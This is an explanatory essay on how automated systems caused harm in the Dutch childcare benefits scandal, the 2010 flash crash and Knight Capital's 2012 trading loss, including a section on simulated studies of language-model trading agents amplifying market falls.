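Zijlstra's paper traces the strict reading through the court's judgments. In July 2011 the court held that a childminding agreement without the hourly price, the hours and the duration gave no right to benefit. In July 2013 it ruled against a parent who had not paid the contributions for 2008 and 2009 until 2013, and let the office set the benefit for both years at zero. A month later a woman argued that repayment had caused her serious financial hardship. The court replied that the law made her liable for the whole amount and left no room to weigh her interests. In 2014 it also rejected an argument based on the European Convention on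 Human Rights, reasoning that an advance payment was not yet the parent's property.

The fullest statement came in June 2016, in a case about three years of benefit. The judges asked the office why it ignored the costs that parents could prove they had paid. The office replied that the law did not allow it to take them into account. It also opposed letting parents keep their benefit if they had paid, say, 95% of their costs, because any percentage would be arbitrary and parents would adjust their behaviour to it. The court agreed that the office could not make the repayment proportionate.

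On 23 October 2019 the court reversed its position and ruled that the office could award benefit for the part of the costs that a parent had paid, and that it had to avoid disproportionate consequences. The court accepted that the strict rule had a preventive effect, but not that this justified taking back the whole benefit. The judges reinterpreted provisions that they had applied the other way for years, without a new law forcing them to.

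The reversal shows a weakness in counting errors. An auditor checking the office's decisions in 2018 against the law as the highest court then interpreted it would have passed most of the full recoveries. After October 2019, the same decisions looked like a shared error that went back years. Measured error rates could have stayed low throughout, and ministers would have learned nothing from them about the damage.

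Ministers did have other warnings. Some childcare organisations had advertised "free childcare", which the law did not allow, and parents who believed them paid no contribution. In August 2013 officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs reported that recovering the full benefit was a very severe penalty for these parents. Lodewijk Asscher, the minister, later told the inquiry that he had not known how many families the rule affected.

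### How the size of a debt became evidence of fraud

Parents whom the office labelled as showing "intent or gross negligence" (Dutch: *opzet of grove schuld*) could not get a personal payment plan, which would have let them repay more slowly. They had to repay the full debt in 24 equal monthly instalments. The invented family, with its debt of €9,600, would have to pay €400 a month. If the same fault appeared in three years' paperwork, the debt would be €28,800 and the instalments €1,200 a month. The office could seize the cars of parents who failed to pay, or force the sale of their homes.

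The label was supposed to mean that the office suspected someone of giving false information on purpose, or of leaving information out, but the office did not always look for evidence of this. Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits office of how its staff handled suspect files, notes that for some periods any debt above a certain amount led directly to the label.

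The two rules were much more harmful together than either was alone, because the all-or-nothing rule turned a shortfall of €240 into a debt of €9,600, and the office could then treat the size of the debt as a sign of bad intent. But the size of the debt depended on how much childcare the family used and was almost no indication of how serious the mistake was. Each rule used the result of an earlier step, just as Dutch agencies accepted one another's income figures without checking them.

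Political pressure made officials more willing to use these powers. In 2013 the media reported that a Bulgarian gang had collected Dutch housing and healthcare benefits through fake addresses. The government gave the benefits office €25 million for extra checks, which the office had to earn back every year by reducing wrongful payments. The Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service carried out a second, broader inquiry. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), concludes that such arrangements gave agencies a reason to look for more fraud even where none existed.

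A new anti-fraud team targeted childcare organisations it suspected and stopped the benefits of whole groups of their customers before anyone had investigated the individual parents. A family could therefore lose its benefit because of the childcare organisation it used. The National Ombudsman examined one such group of 232 families in 2017 and found that the office had been disproportionately harsh with them.

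### The risk classification model

The benefits office also had a computer program, the risk classification model, which it used from April 2013 to November 2019 for childcare and housing benefit. It worked as follows:

1. Each month, before the office paid out benefits, the model examined new applications and changes to existing ones.
2. It gave each a risk score by weighing several dozen indicators. The weights changed over time, because the model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications.
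3. The office took the applications with the highest scores and passed them to staff.
4. An official compared each one with the legal requirements, usually after writing to the applicant for documents, and decided whether to raise, lower, stop or leave the benefit.

New applicants waited for their money until the official had finished the review. People who already received benefit were supposed to keep the old amount in the meantime, although Amnesty International writes that the office suspended the benefits of parents whom the model selected. The score was therefore binding only in that it could delay a family's money. It determined which families an official reviewed, but the official still decided how much benefit they would get.

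One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in July 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and the office shut the model down permanently that month. A later analysis found that another indicator, linked to the Dutch citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect. The people the model selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality.

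The officials who received the files could not see why the model had picked them. Amnesty therefore calls the model a black box and argues that it left parents unable to defend themselves. When parents asked which document was missing or wrong, they often got no answer.

### What the office found when it checked its own files

By 2024 several bodies had examined the model's design, but nobody had established what happened to the people it selected. The benefits office tried to do so in a December 2024 study. An earlier count used in the study showed that the model had selected nearly 93,000 applications (66,828 for housing benefit and 26,054 for childcare benefit). Staff lowered or stopped the benefit in 60–70% of them. In childcare cases, the office recovered 45% of the benefit on average, so many families lost only part of it. Applicants filed about 3,700 objections and 334 court appeals.

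Just over 80,000 people applied. By the time of the count, the government had recognised about 5,500 of them, or 7%, as victims of the scandal.

The researchers then compared how staff had handled different kinds of files. For childcare, they took 600 files the model had selected and 600 the office had picked by a much cruder method called "high benefit, high risk". That method assumed large benefits were more likely to contain errors, and it requires no more ability than sorting a list by amount. The table gives the main childcare results.

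| Childcare files | Selected by the model | Selected for a high benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Parent later recognised as a victim | 146 of 500 | 145 of 500 |
| Staff telephoned the parent or a third party | 96 of 600 | 77 of 600 |
| Staff sent a reminder after an incomplete reply or none | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |
| Parent objected or asked for a review | 67 of 600 | 81 of 600 |
| Objection or review succeeded | 46 of 67 | 51 of 81 |
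| Office entered the parent in a fraud register within a year | 17 of 600 | 24 of 600 |
| Staff marked the parent "treat differently" | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |

The first row excludes 100 files from each group that the researchers had chosen because they belonged to recognised victims. Among the remaining files, victims were equally common whether a self-learning model or a crude rule had picked the file. Staff treated the model's files slightly better on several other measures. Dienst Toeslagen concluded that it had no indication that staff handled files more harshly when the model had selected them.

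The last row is the main exception. Once an official had marked someone "treat differently", every later change or new application from that person went to staff for a manual check. The difference between 233 and 186 is unlikely to be due to chance. But staff asked for new documents the next time in only seven of the 233 cases.

The figures on reminders and objections matter more for the correction rate. By law, the office had to send a request for information, then a reminder, and could stop the benefit only after the reminder's deadline had passed. Yet most parents whose reply was missing or incomplete got no reminder, and in some procedures the office sent the reminder and stopped the benefit in the same letter. Few parents objected, but about two-thirds of those who did were successful. The parents with the strongest cases were probably the most likely to object, so one can't apply their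 success rate to the rest. It still suggests that many mistaken decisions stood because nobody contested them.

### How far the study can be trusted

The researchers took 100 files from each of five outcomes (stopped, cut by a lot, cut by a little, unchanged and raised), plus the 100 recognised victims, and did the same for the comparison group. This helps in comparing procedures, but both groups contain the same number of stopped benefits by design, so the sample cannot show whether the model's files ended in a stopped benefit more often than the high-benefit files.

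The match between 146 and 145 is also uncertain, because with 500 files on each side, the true shares could differ by five or six percentage points. The comparison failed altogether for housing benefit because the researchers used files that staff had already flagged after an earlier check, and nobody had done a new check on many of them.

Employees of the benefits office who had never handled the model's cases coded the files. Two outside professors, Rick van Baaren and Peter van der Heijden, supervised the design and checked the results. But the coders recorded only what their colleagues had done, without judging whether a decision was correct or whether the file should have been selected. The office says it can no longer reconstruct the selection.

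Of the 26,054 childcare applications that the model selected, 3,085 (almost 12%) led to a finding of "intent or gross negligence", the most damaging label, compared with less than 1% for housing benefit. The researchers had no such figure for the high-benefit files, so nobody knows whether 12% was unusual. The two professors also warned that staff may have been unnecessarily harsh with every group.

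That warning fits the rest of the evidence. The study compares two groups of parents who were both under the all-or-nothing rule, so it can't measure the harm the rule did to both groups.

Many of the victims in the sample were probably harmed by a different check or in a different year. In each of the five outcome groups, between 26 and 35 of the 100 childcare files that the model had selected belonged to people later recognised as victims. This includes the groups in which staff left the benefit unchanged or raised it, decisions that can hardly have ruined anyone.

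### Discrimination without harsher treatment

Amnesty International concludes that using the model amounted to racial profiling. The December 2024 study doesn't contradict this, because the choice of whom to check can be discriminatory even if staff treat everyone the same afterwards.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the model selects 2% of Dutch applicants and 4% of comparable applicants without Dutch citizenship. If staff then stop the benefit in half of the selected cases in each group, 2% of applicants without Dutch citizenship lose it, compared with 1% of Dutch applicants. A researcher who looks only at the selected files will find no difference between the groups. The benefits office's researchers found no information about nationality in the files they read, which suggests that staff did not use it in their decisions, but nationality had already affected which applicants the model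 selected.

Amnesty does not attribute all of the scandal's harms to the model. About 44,000 people had received compensation by June 2026. The 5,500 recognised victims selected by the model equal about one-eighth of that number, although the two counts are more than two years apart. Some of those 5,500 would have been victims anyway. The office also used the risk scores for purposes other than selecting files, but the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers found in 2023 that sharing them with partner organisations had not led directly to cuts in benefits.

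The model's ability seems to have made even less difference. Staff cut or stopped at least 60% of the benefits it selected, so a perfect model selecting the same number of files could have raised the number of cuts by at most two-thirds, while the all-or-nothing rule multiplied the invented family's debt by 50. A more accurate model might also have made things worse for parents, because it would have found more incomplete contracts and missing payments and sent more families with trivial faults to officials who had to reclaim everything.

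### The dispute over who was a victim

The government initially expected several thousand victims, but its compensation scheme has paid 44,000 people. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of them were not victims, citing internal documents and seven people close to the assessments. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarizes the findings. Each of these parents had received €30,000 or more, so payments to them would total at least €600 million.

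The government recognised many parents as victims because they reported that the office had stopped their benefit without first giving them a chance to prove they were entitled to it. Officials assumed the office's record of its letters was incomplete and decided to believe the parents. In February 2026 the Staatssecretaris van Financiën's *Toeslagen* (2026), a letter from the responsible minister to parliament, reported that government auditors considered the record accurate and complete. The auditors drew no conclusion about who was a victim, which according to the letter requires an individual judgment.

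If the record is right, the scheme made the same error in the parents' favour in thousands of cases, because it decided them all on a single assumption about the evidence. But a letter in the record doesn't prove that the office treated a parent properly. The auditors examined a mass mailing process. The study of December 2024 covered files that officials had checked by hand, and found that most parents who failed to reply got no reminder. A parent could also have received every letter and still lost a year's benefit because of €200.

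The ministry did not expressly deny NRC's report, but said nobody could draw a firm conclusion without reassessing every file. It does not plan to reassess them all or to reclaim the money, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). In September, Ceulemans, a member of parliament, proposed a motion calling on the government to immediately stop paying compensation unless it had first checked the letter records (*Motie van het lid Ceulemans over per direct stoppen met financiële compensatie*, 2026).

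The dispute also makes the model's share of the harm less certain. If 20,000 of the 44,000 people recognized as victims were not victims, but all 5,500 people the model selected were, its share would rise from about 13% to 23%. If the mistaken recognitions were spread evenly across both groups, the share would stay at about 13%.

Many parents are still waiting for compensation for further losses such as damage to their health. One foundation that handles these claims settles about 300 a month but would need to settle at least 675 to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that the government will probably miss that deadline, and that each year of delay costs about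 €200 million.

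## How automated traders amplified one another in the flash crash of 2010

Robodebt and the Dutch benefit rules did their damage over years, giving officials many chances to stop it. In the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell 5–6% in about four and a half minutes, then recovered most of the loss within half an hour. The trading programs involved belonged to many firms, and their reactions to one another caused the damage. Nobody has shown that any of the programs malfunctioned.

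### Who trades index futures

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The buyer and seller agree on a price for the index and settle the difference in cash on a later date, so no shares change hands. One contract was worth about $55,000 in May 2010. A fund that owns billions of dollars of shares and fears a fall can keep its shares and sell E-minis. If the market drops, its gain on the futures offsets its loss on the shares.

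All E-mini trading takes place on an electronic platform run by the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Unmatched orders wait in the order book. The exchange's computer fills the best-priced orders first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest first. Each trade is binding, and no official reviews it before it takes effect.

Because buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment, market makers buy from people who want to sell now and sell to others a little later at a slightly higher price. They can lose heavily on contracts they still hold when the price falls, so they hold few. High-frequency traders do similar work by computer, within thousandths of a second. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, sorted more than 15,000 E-mini accounts by trading pattern and classified 16 as high-frequency traders. In the three days before the crash, those 16 accounts did 34%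 of the trading. None had any duty to keep trading when the market became difficult.

### The afternoon of 6 May

Prices had been falling all day because of worries about European debt, and buy orders were already scarce. The *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, produced jointly by two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened next.

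At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. The report did not name the company, but CNNMoney noted that the press had widely identified it as Waddell & Reed. The company used a program set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 20,000 contracts traded in one minute, the program's target for the next was 1,800.

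This rule is reasonable on most days, because high volume usually means there are plenty of buyers. On 6 May, however, high-frequency traders were among the first to buy the program's contracts, and they did not want to keep them. They quickly resold them, often to one another, which traders call a "hot potato" effect. Every resale added to the volume, and the program's formula did not distinguish between a contract that a pension fund had bought to keep and one that two trading firms had passed back and forth. The program therefore sold faster even though few lasting buyers had appeared.

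The selling spread to shares through arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheaper and selling it where it is more expensive. As the E-mini fell, arbitrageurs bought it and sold either the shares in the index or SPY, a fund that holds those shares.

At about 2:42 the E-mini's price began to fall steeply, losing nearly 5% in three and a half minutes. Shortly before the bottom, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had bought earlier. By 2:45:28, the order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The big seller had sold about 35,000 contracts by then. At its average speed, it could have used up all the remaining buy orders in less than half a minute.

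At that moment the exchange's computer stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

The pause applied only to the E-mini, and many shares kept falling. Small investors had left stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a set level, and these orders now met very few buyers. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then recovered to $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from the securities' 2:40 prices. Exchanges later cancelled such trades. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its price before the drop.

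### How a program can speed itself up

The same company had sold as many contracts before without causing a crash. According to the regulators' report, it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts in that earlier sale, compared with about 20 minutes for the sale on 6 May. In the earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with several programs that took account of price and time as well as volume.

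The 9% rule explains only part of this difference. In the three days before the crash, traders exchanged about 2.4 million E-mini contracts in each 405-minute session, or about 5,900 a minute. At 9% of that volume, the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and taken roughly two hours and 20 minutes to finish. It finished in 20 minutes because volume during the sale was at least seven times as high. Some of the extra volume came from frightened investors and some from the program's own sales.

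A simple model shows how the second part works. If the program sells S contracts in one minute, its sales in the next minute are

p × (V + k × S)

Here p is the program's target share, V is the trading volume unrelated to the program, and k is the number of times each contract it sells changes hands within the minute, including the program's own sale. If pk is below 1, the program's sales rise until they settle at pV ÷ (1 − pk). If pk is 1 or more, they grow without limit, which at p = 9% happens once k reaches about 11.

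The table uses an invented V of 20,000 contracts a minute and starts the program at 1,800.

| Times each contract changes hands (k) | pk | Level at which sales per minute settle | Time to sell 75,000 contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no resale) | 0.09 | 1,978 | about 38 minutes |
| 5 | 0.45 | 3,273 | about 24 minutes |
| 10 | 0.90 | 18,000 | about 10 minutes |
| 12 | 1.08 | none; they keep growing | about 8 minutes |

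The point at which growth becomes unlimited matters less than one might expect when the order is limited in size. A k of 10 is almost as bad as a k of 12, and even a k of 5 cuts the time by more than a third. The model also leaves out prices. A falling price attracts bargain hunters who keep what they buy, which lowers k, but it also scares other buyers away.

A minimum price or a cap on contracts per minute would have broken this loop at any value of k. Either takes a line or two of code, so the program did not need to be more intelligent to avoid the loop. The rule was also much less dangerous in a quiet market than in a volatile one, so assessing the program by itself would have missed most of the risk.

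Tight coupling also left people little chance to intervene. The company's staff could in principle have switched off the program at any time in the 13 minutes before the pause, but the steep fall began only three and a half minutes before it. In that time they would have had to notice the fall, work out that their own order might be involved and decide what to do.

### Whether the big sale was to blame

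The exchange disputed the regulators' emphasis on one order. In a reply reproduced by the blog Misunderstood Finance, it noted that the order's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. In the steepest three and a half minutes, the program accounted for less than 5% of sales. It sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising.

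The percentages are a weaker defence than they look because resales inflate the total volume from which they are calculated. If each contract changes hands ten times, a single seller can account for all the lasting selling but only 10% of the volume. A program that follows the previous minute's volume will also fall below its target share whenever volume is growing. At a share of 5%, there were 19 other sales for every contract the program sold. The exchange's figure is consistent with all 19 being resales of that contract, which would make k 20 and the loop explosive, and with none of them being resales, which would make k 1 and leave hardly any loop.

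The big sell order was far larger than the middlemen, the high-frequency traders and slower market makers, could absorb. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought. Most of these went to a group of traders that probably included many arbitrageurs. Kyle concludes in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that the high-frequency traders' holdings were too small to have caused or prevented the crash, though their resales probably made it worse by speeding up the big sale.

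The exchange's point about timing is harder to answer. The program sold about 40,000 of its 75,000 contracts after the pause, under the same 9% rule, while the price was recovering. Rapid selling therefore brought the price down only while the order book was nearly empty, before buyers returned.

Kirilenko and colleagues also compared the high-frequency traders' second-by-second behaviour during the crash with the three ordinary days before it, and found the same relationship between price changes and what these traders bought or sold. Their summary for the LSE explains that these traders, unlike traditional market makers, tend to buy just before prices rise and sell just before they fall. This normal behaviour was harmful during the crash because selling 2,000 contracts has a much larger effect when only 1,050 buy orders are left than when there are 100,000.

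These findings rest on records that identify the account behind every completed trade, so they are good evidence of who bought and sold. But the records leave out orders that never led to a trade, so they can't show who had been offering to buy that morning and then withdrew. Those withdrawals may have mattered as much as the selling.

### Broken links between markets

Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen obtained the big seller's trading records and put more weight on the connections between markets. Normally, arbitrage lets someone selling E-minis in Chicago reach people who want to buy SPY in New York. Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that these connections failed shortly before prices collapsed, and that the shares whose prices first diverged across exchanges were the first to crash. At the worst point, a trader could buy the E-mini for over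 1% less than buyers were offering for SPY, but traders did not take this almost certain profit.

The seller was one of the main victims of its own program. It sold most of its contracts after the breakdown and, by their estimate, lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2.4–5.6% of the order's value, by selling too cheaply.

On this account, the link between futures and shares carried the fall from Chicago to New York, but while it worked it also spread the selling across more buyers. Cutting the link would therefore not necessarily have made the E-mini safer. The journal abstract of Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* calls the evidence "suggestive", which is fair, because the timing of the breakdown doesn't show why arbitrageurs stopped. They may have been reacting to the same danger that drove off other buyers.

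### The spoofing case

Five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, with helping to cause it. Sarao had used spoof orders, which a trader intends to cancel before anyone accepts them. Many traders and programs treat a surplus of sell orders as a sign that the price is about to fall, so a fake surplus can push the price down.

Sarao used a simple program. The *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois describes how it placed four to six very large sell orders a few price steps above the best offer. Whenever the market moved, the program shifted all the orders by the same amount, usually within half a second, so that almost nobody could accept them. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident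 Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the program ran for more than four hours on 6 May. Its orders made up 20–29% of the sell side of the book.

Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud, and the civil court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that a judge later sentenced him to a year of home detention instead of jail because of his "extraordinary cooperation" with the government. In the civil settlement, he admitted contributing to the imbalance in the order book. His plea and this admission are good evidence of what he did and intended, but they fall far short of showing that the crash would not have happened without him.

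Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tested this using every change in the E-mini's visible order book, recorded to the millisecond. They found little or no relationship between large orders placed that far from the current price and later price movements. They consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and find the data consistent with the regulators' account of a large, clumsy sale in a nervous market. The court's figures also suggest that Sarao was not the cause. The E-mini fell by an average of more than one price step while his program was running, but by around 200 in the steepest part of the crash. Sarao had also cancelled his orders at 2:40, about two minutes before the steep fall began.

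This evidence doesn't rule out Sarao as a contributor. His orders were in the book for the first eight minutes of the big sale, and Aldrich and colleagues accept that they can't rule out that some program was watching that part of the book and withdrew because of them. Their data include every visible order but not who placed it, and outside researchers can't see the instructions that other firms' programs were following. Nobody can test what would have happened that afternoon without Sarao, or without the fund company. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, wrote the day after the regulators' report that "there was no one culprit" (*Crash Cart*, 2010), and later research has given little reason to disagree.

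### What five seconds could do

The five-second pause in E-mini trading was also automatic. The exchange's computer checks whether a chain of stop-loss orders is about to push the price beyond a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points. If so, it suspends trading for a few seconds. It does this without forecasting the market or understanding why the price is falling. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and the market reopens with an auction. Five seconds is too short for most people to read a screen and decide what to do, but it is long enough for programs to place new buy orders.

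The exchange credits the pause with the recovery, and the timing is striking. Aldrich and colleagues point to another possible cause. From about the start of the crash, reports of SPY trades reached the market later and later, so traders were looking at old prices. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds, at which point the reporting system began to label these trades as late. Buyers may have returned because they could again tell which prices were current. The researchers call this idea preliminary and allow that the pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient. Because the pause and the labeling came so close together, and in a single crash, one can't separate their effects.

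### Similar loops among AI trading agents

Several recent studies have looked for such loops among AI agents, programs in which a language model decides what to buy and sell. They used simulated markets, which researchers can rerun as often as they like. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) first showed three language models a range of market situations and recorded how often each sold. They then filled a simulated market with agents that sold at those rates. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes.

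In a simulation without any agents, a large sale modelled on the one in 2010 pushed the price down by 9.2%. With 400 agents based on a DeepSeek model, the price fell by 17.3%, and with 800 it fell by 23.7%. These agents tended to sell when the price had dropped and their holdings had lost money, so each round of sales gave other agents a reason to sell. Falling prices drove this feedback loop, whereas trading volume drove the one in 2010. The fall was larger when the agents acted faster, reaching 35.9% when the 400 made a decision every minute. Agents based on an OpenAI model that never traded on price movements alone added nothing to the fall.

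Two crude rules outside the language model each removed the effect of the 400 agents. One froze all new orders for ten minutes after a sharp drop, and the other stopped any agent from trading once it had lost 3%. But when an ordinary stop-loss, which sells at the same 3% loss, replaced the second rule, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. The first forced sales pushed other agents past their own limits. The stop-loss and the rule it replaced are both fixed and formal, and both look like prudent protection for a single investor.

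These percentages are not forecasts for a real exchange, because they depend on the imaginary share being thinly traded and on how quickly the simulated bargain hunters respond. The selling habits also come from only nine answers per situation, although resampling those answers kept the 17.3% figure between 15.8% and 18.1%.

More capable models may be more likely to act alike. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each response that followed the gap between the share's price and its true value, then compared the remainders. These were more alike among models with higher scores on general ability tests, whether or not the same company had made them. As with the correlated errors in Robodebt, adding more such traders does not average out the shared part. In the researchers'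 data, the average of even an unlimited number of such models would keep about half the variance of a single one.

Acting alike helped when the models had good information. In the simulated market, the price stayed closer to the true value as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then gave every agent the same commentary, which falsely claimed that the share was worth 25–30% less than its displayed value. With only language models trading, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as with random traders. But the commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so the result partly measures how readily they follow instructions. The link with ability is also tentative, because the 21 pairs are drawn from the same seven models and so are not independent observations.

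A crash doesn't require traders to imitate one another. Wang and Saxena's agents never looked at one another's decisions, but they sold together because they responded in the same way to the same falling price. A 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee is therefore reassuring only about imitation. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that they repeated a classic test of herding, originally run on financial professionals, with language models. The models relied on their own private information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals, and were less likely to copy the crowd.

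Buying models from different companies may not help much if the problem is that the models respond in the same way. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) simulates automated advisers that manage ordinary clients' money using the same market data and risk models. Market-wide selling fell when the automated rules acted less in step, but not when clients were spread across several model providers.

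## How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

In the flash crash, programs at many firms amplified one another's trades, but Knight Capital's losses came from its own software. Knight was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold hundreds of millions of shares that no customer had ordered. Knight lost more than $460 million, almost two and a half times the 2011 pre-tax profit given in Knight Capital Group's annual report, *Form 10-K*.

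The most detailed account of the loss is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) penalized the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings, so nobody tested them at a hearing.

### What an order router does

An order router is a program that sends a broker's orders to the exchanges and other venues where shares trade. When one venue doesn't have enough shares on offer to fill a customer's order, known as the parent order, the router sends out several smaller child orders.

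Suppose a customer wants to buy 1,000 shares, and the router finds 400 for sale on one exchange, 350 on a second and 250 on a third. It sends a child order to each. A counter adds up the shares as the trades go through, and the router stops when the total reaches 1,000. If the counter fails and the total stays at zero, the router keeps buying for as long as it can find sellers.

A router doesn't have to assess what a share is worth or whether buying it is wise, because the customer has already decided that. Knight's router, SMARS, was fast and handled 1% or more of all trading in listed US shares.

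### The eighth server

The New York Stock Exchange planned to open a program for small investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part. Knight meant the new code to replace Power Peg, a function it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

Knight's programmers also reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. On a server with the new code, "yes" now meant that the order was for the exchange's new program, but on a server with only the old code, it still switched on Power Peg.

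By then Power Peg no longer worked properly. It had relied on a counter like the one in the example to stop sending child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and didn't retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would have kept sending child orders indefinitely if anything had switched it on, but nothing did for seven years.

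SMARS ran on eight servers, and from 27 July Knight installed the new code on a few of them at a time. A technician forgot to copy it to one server. Knight had no written procedure that required a second technician to check, and nobody noticed the mistake.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which sent child orders in rapid succession regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but it didn't pass this information to the router.

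Any one of several small changes would have prevented the failure. For example, Power Peg would have stayed dormant if Knight had used a new flag, and it would have stopped after filling each order once if its counter had worked. Instead, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 trades for each order. Those trades totaled more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It was short about $3.15 billion in the other 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not have and would need to buy them back.

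### What people saw and did

The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m., when some customers' orders for early trading began causing one of Knight's systems to send automated emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of employees had received 97 of these emails by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them. Nobody used them to find the fault after the market opened, although they named the function responsible.

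The trouble was visible outside Knight almost at once. In the first minute, trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was 12% above the average of the previous seven days, and by the third minute it was 116% above, according to Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*. The exchange's chief executive said the exchange contacted Knight within minutes of the opening bell.

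Senior people at Knight also saw a large position building up when the market opened. It was in an account that held positions from several sources, including trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's order, so they couldn't quickly tell where it was coming from. The monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, and heavy trading made the screen's figures late and inaccurate.

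Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. SMARS went on trading while the technology team looked for the cause. The team seems to have mainly suspected the software that Knight had just installed, and they removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Power Peg was on those servers too, and customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", so those servers began to fail in the same way as the eighth.

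If customers' orders were spread evenly across the servers, the removal would have multiplied the number of orders going wrong by eight. The SEC doesn't say when this step happened or how many orders it affected. It may have caused the peak in trading volume on the exchange at 9:58, when volume reached six times the recent average.

Undoing the latest change is a sensible first response to a new fault, and it often works. It failed here because the change included both the code on the servers and the flag on the orders, and Knight undid only the code.

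The router made about 1,500 trades a second, too many for anyone to review individually. That speed made each minute of delay extremely expensive, but the failure lasted 45 minutes because Knight tried to repair the system while it was still trading. David Lauer, who had worked at a high-speed trading firm, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that "even just a minute or two would have been surprising". People noticed the failure in the first few minutes, and they didn't need to understand what was wrong with the router to switch it off.

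### How soon a limit would have stopped it

Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10.2 million a minute and $170,000 a second. The day after the failure, *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012) reported a loss of about $10 million a minute.

Halting trading by mistake would have cost Knight far less than the failure did. Its market-making business brought in $704 million of revenue in 2011, or roughly $7,000 for each minute the market was open, assuming about 250 trading days of six and a half hours. An average minute of the failure therefore cost as much as closing that business for more than three and a half trading days, not counting any customers who might have gone elsewhere.

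Suppose Knight had set a firm-wide loss limit of L million dollars that automatically stopped all orders. If losses had built up at a steady rate, trading would have stopped after L ÷ 10.2 minutes. The volume figures suggest a slower start, so the table also covers a loss rate that climbs evenly from zero. The loss after t minutes would then have been 460 × (t ÷ 45)², and trading would have stopped after 45 × √(L ÷ 460) minutes.

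| Loss limit | Time to stop at a steady loss rate | Time to stop if the rate climbs from zero | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 6 seconds | 2.1 minutes | 99.8% |
| $10 million | 59 seconds | 6.6 minutes | 98% |
| $50 million | 4.9 minutes | 14.8 minutes | 89% |
| $100 million | 9.8 minutes | 21 minutes | 78% |

One of Knight's trading groups already used automatic stops of this kind to shut down certain strategies when losses passed a limit, but nothing similar covered the whole firm.

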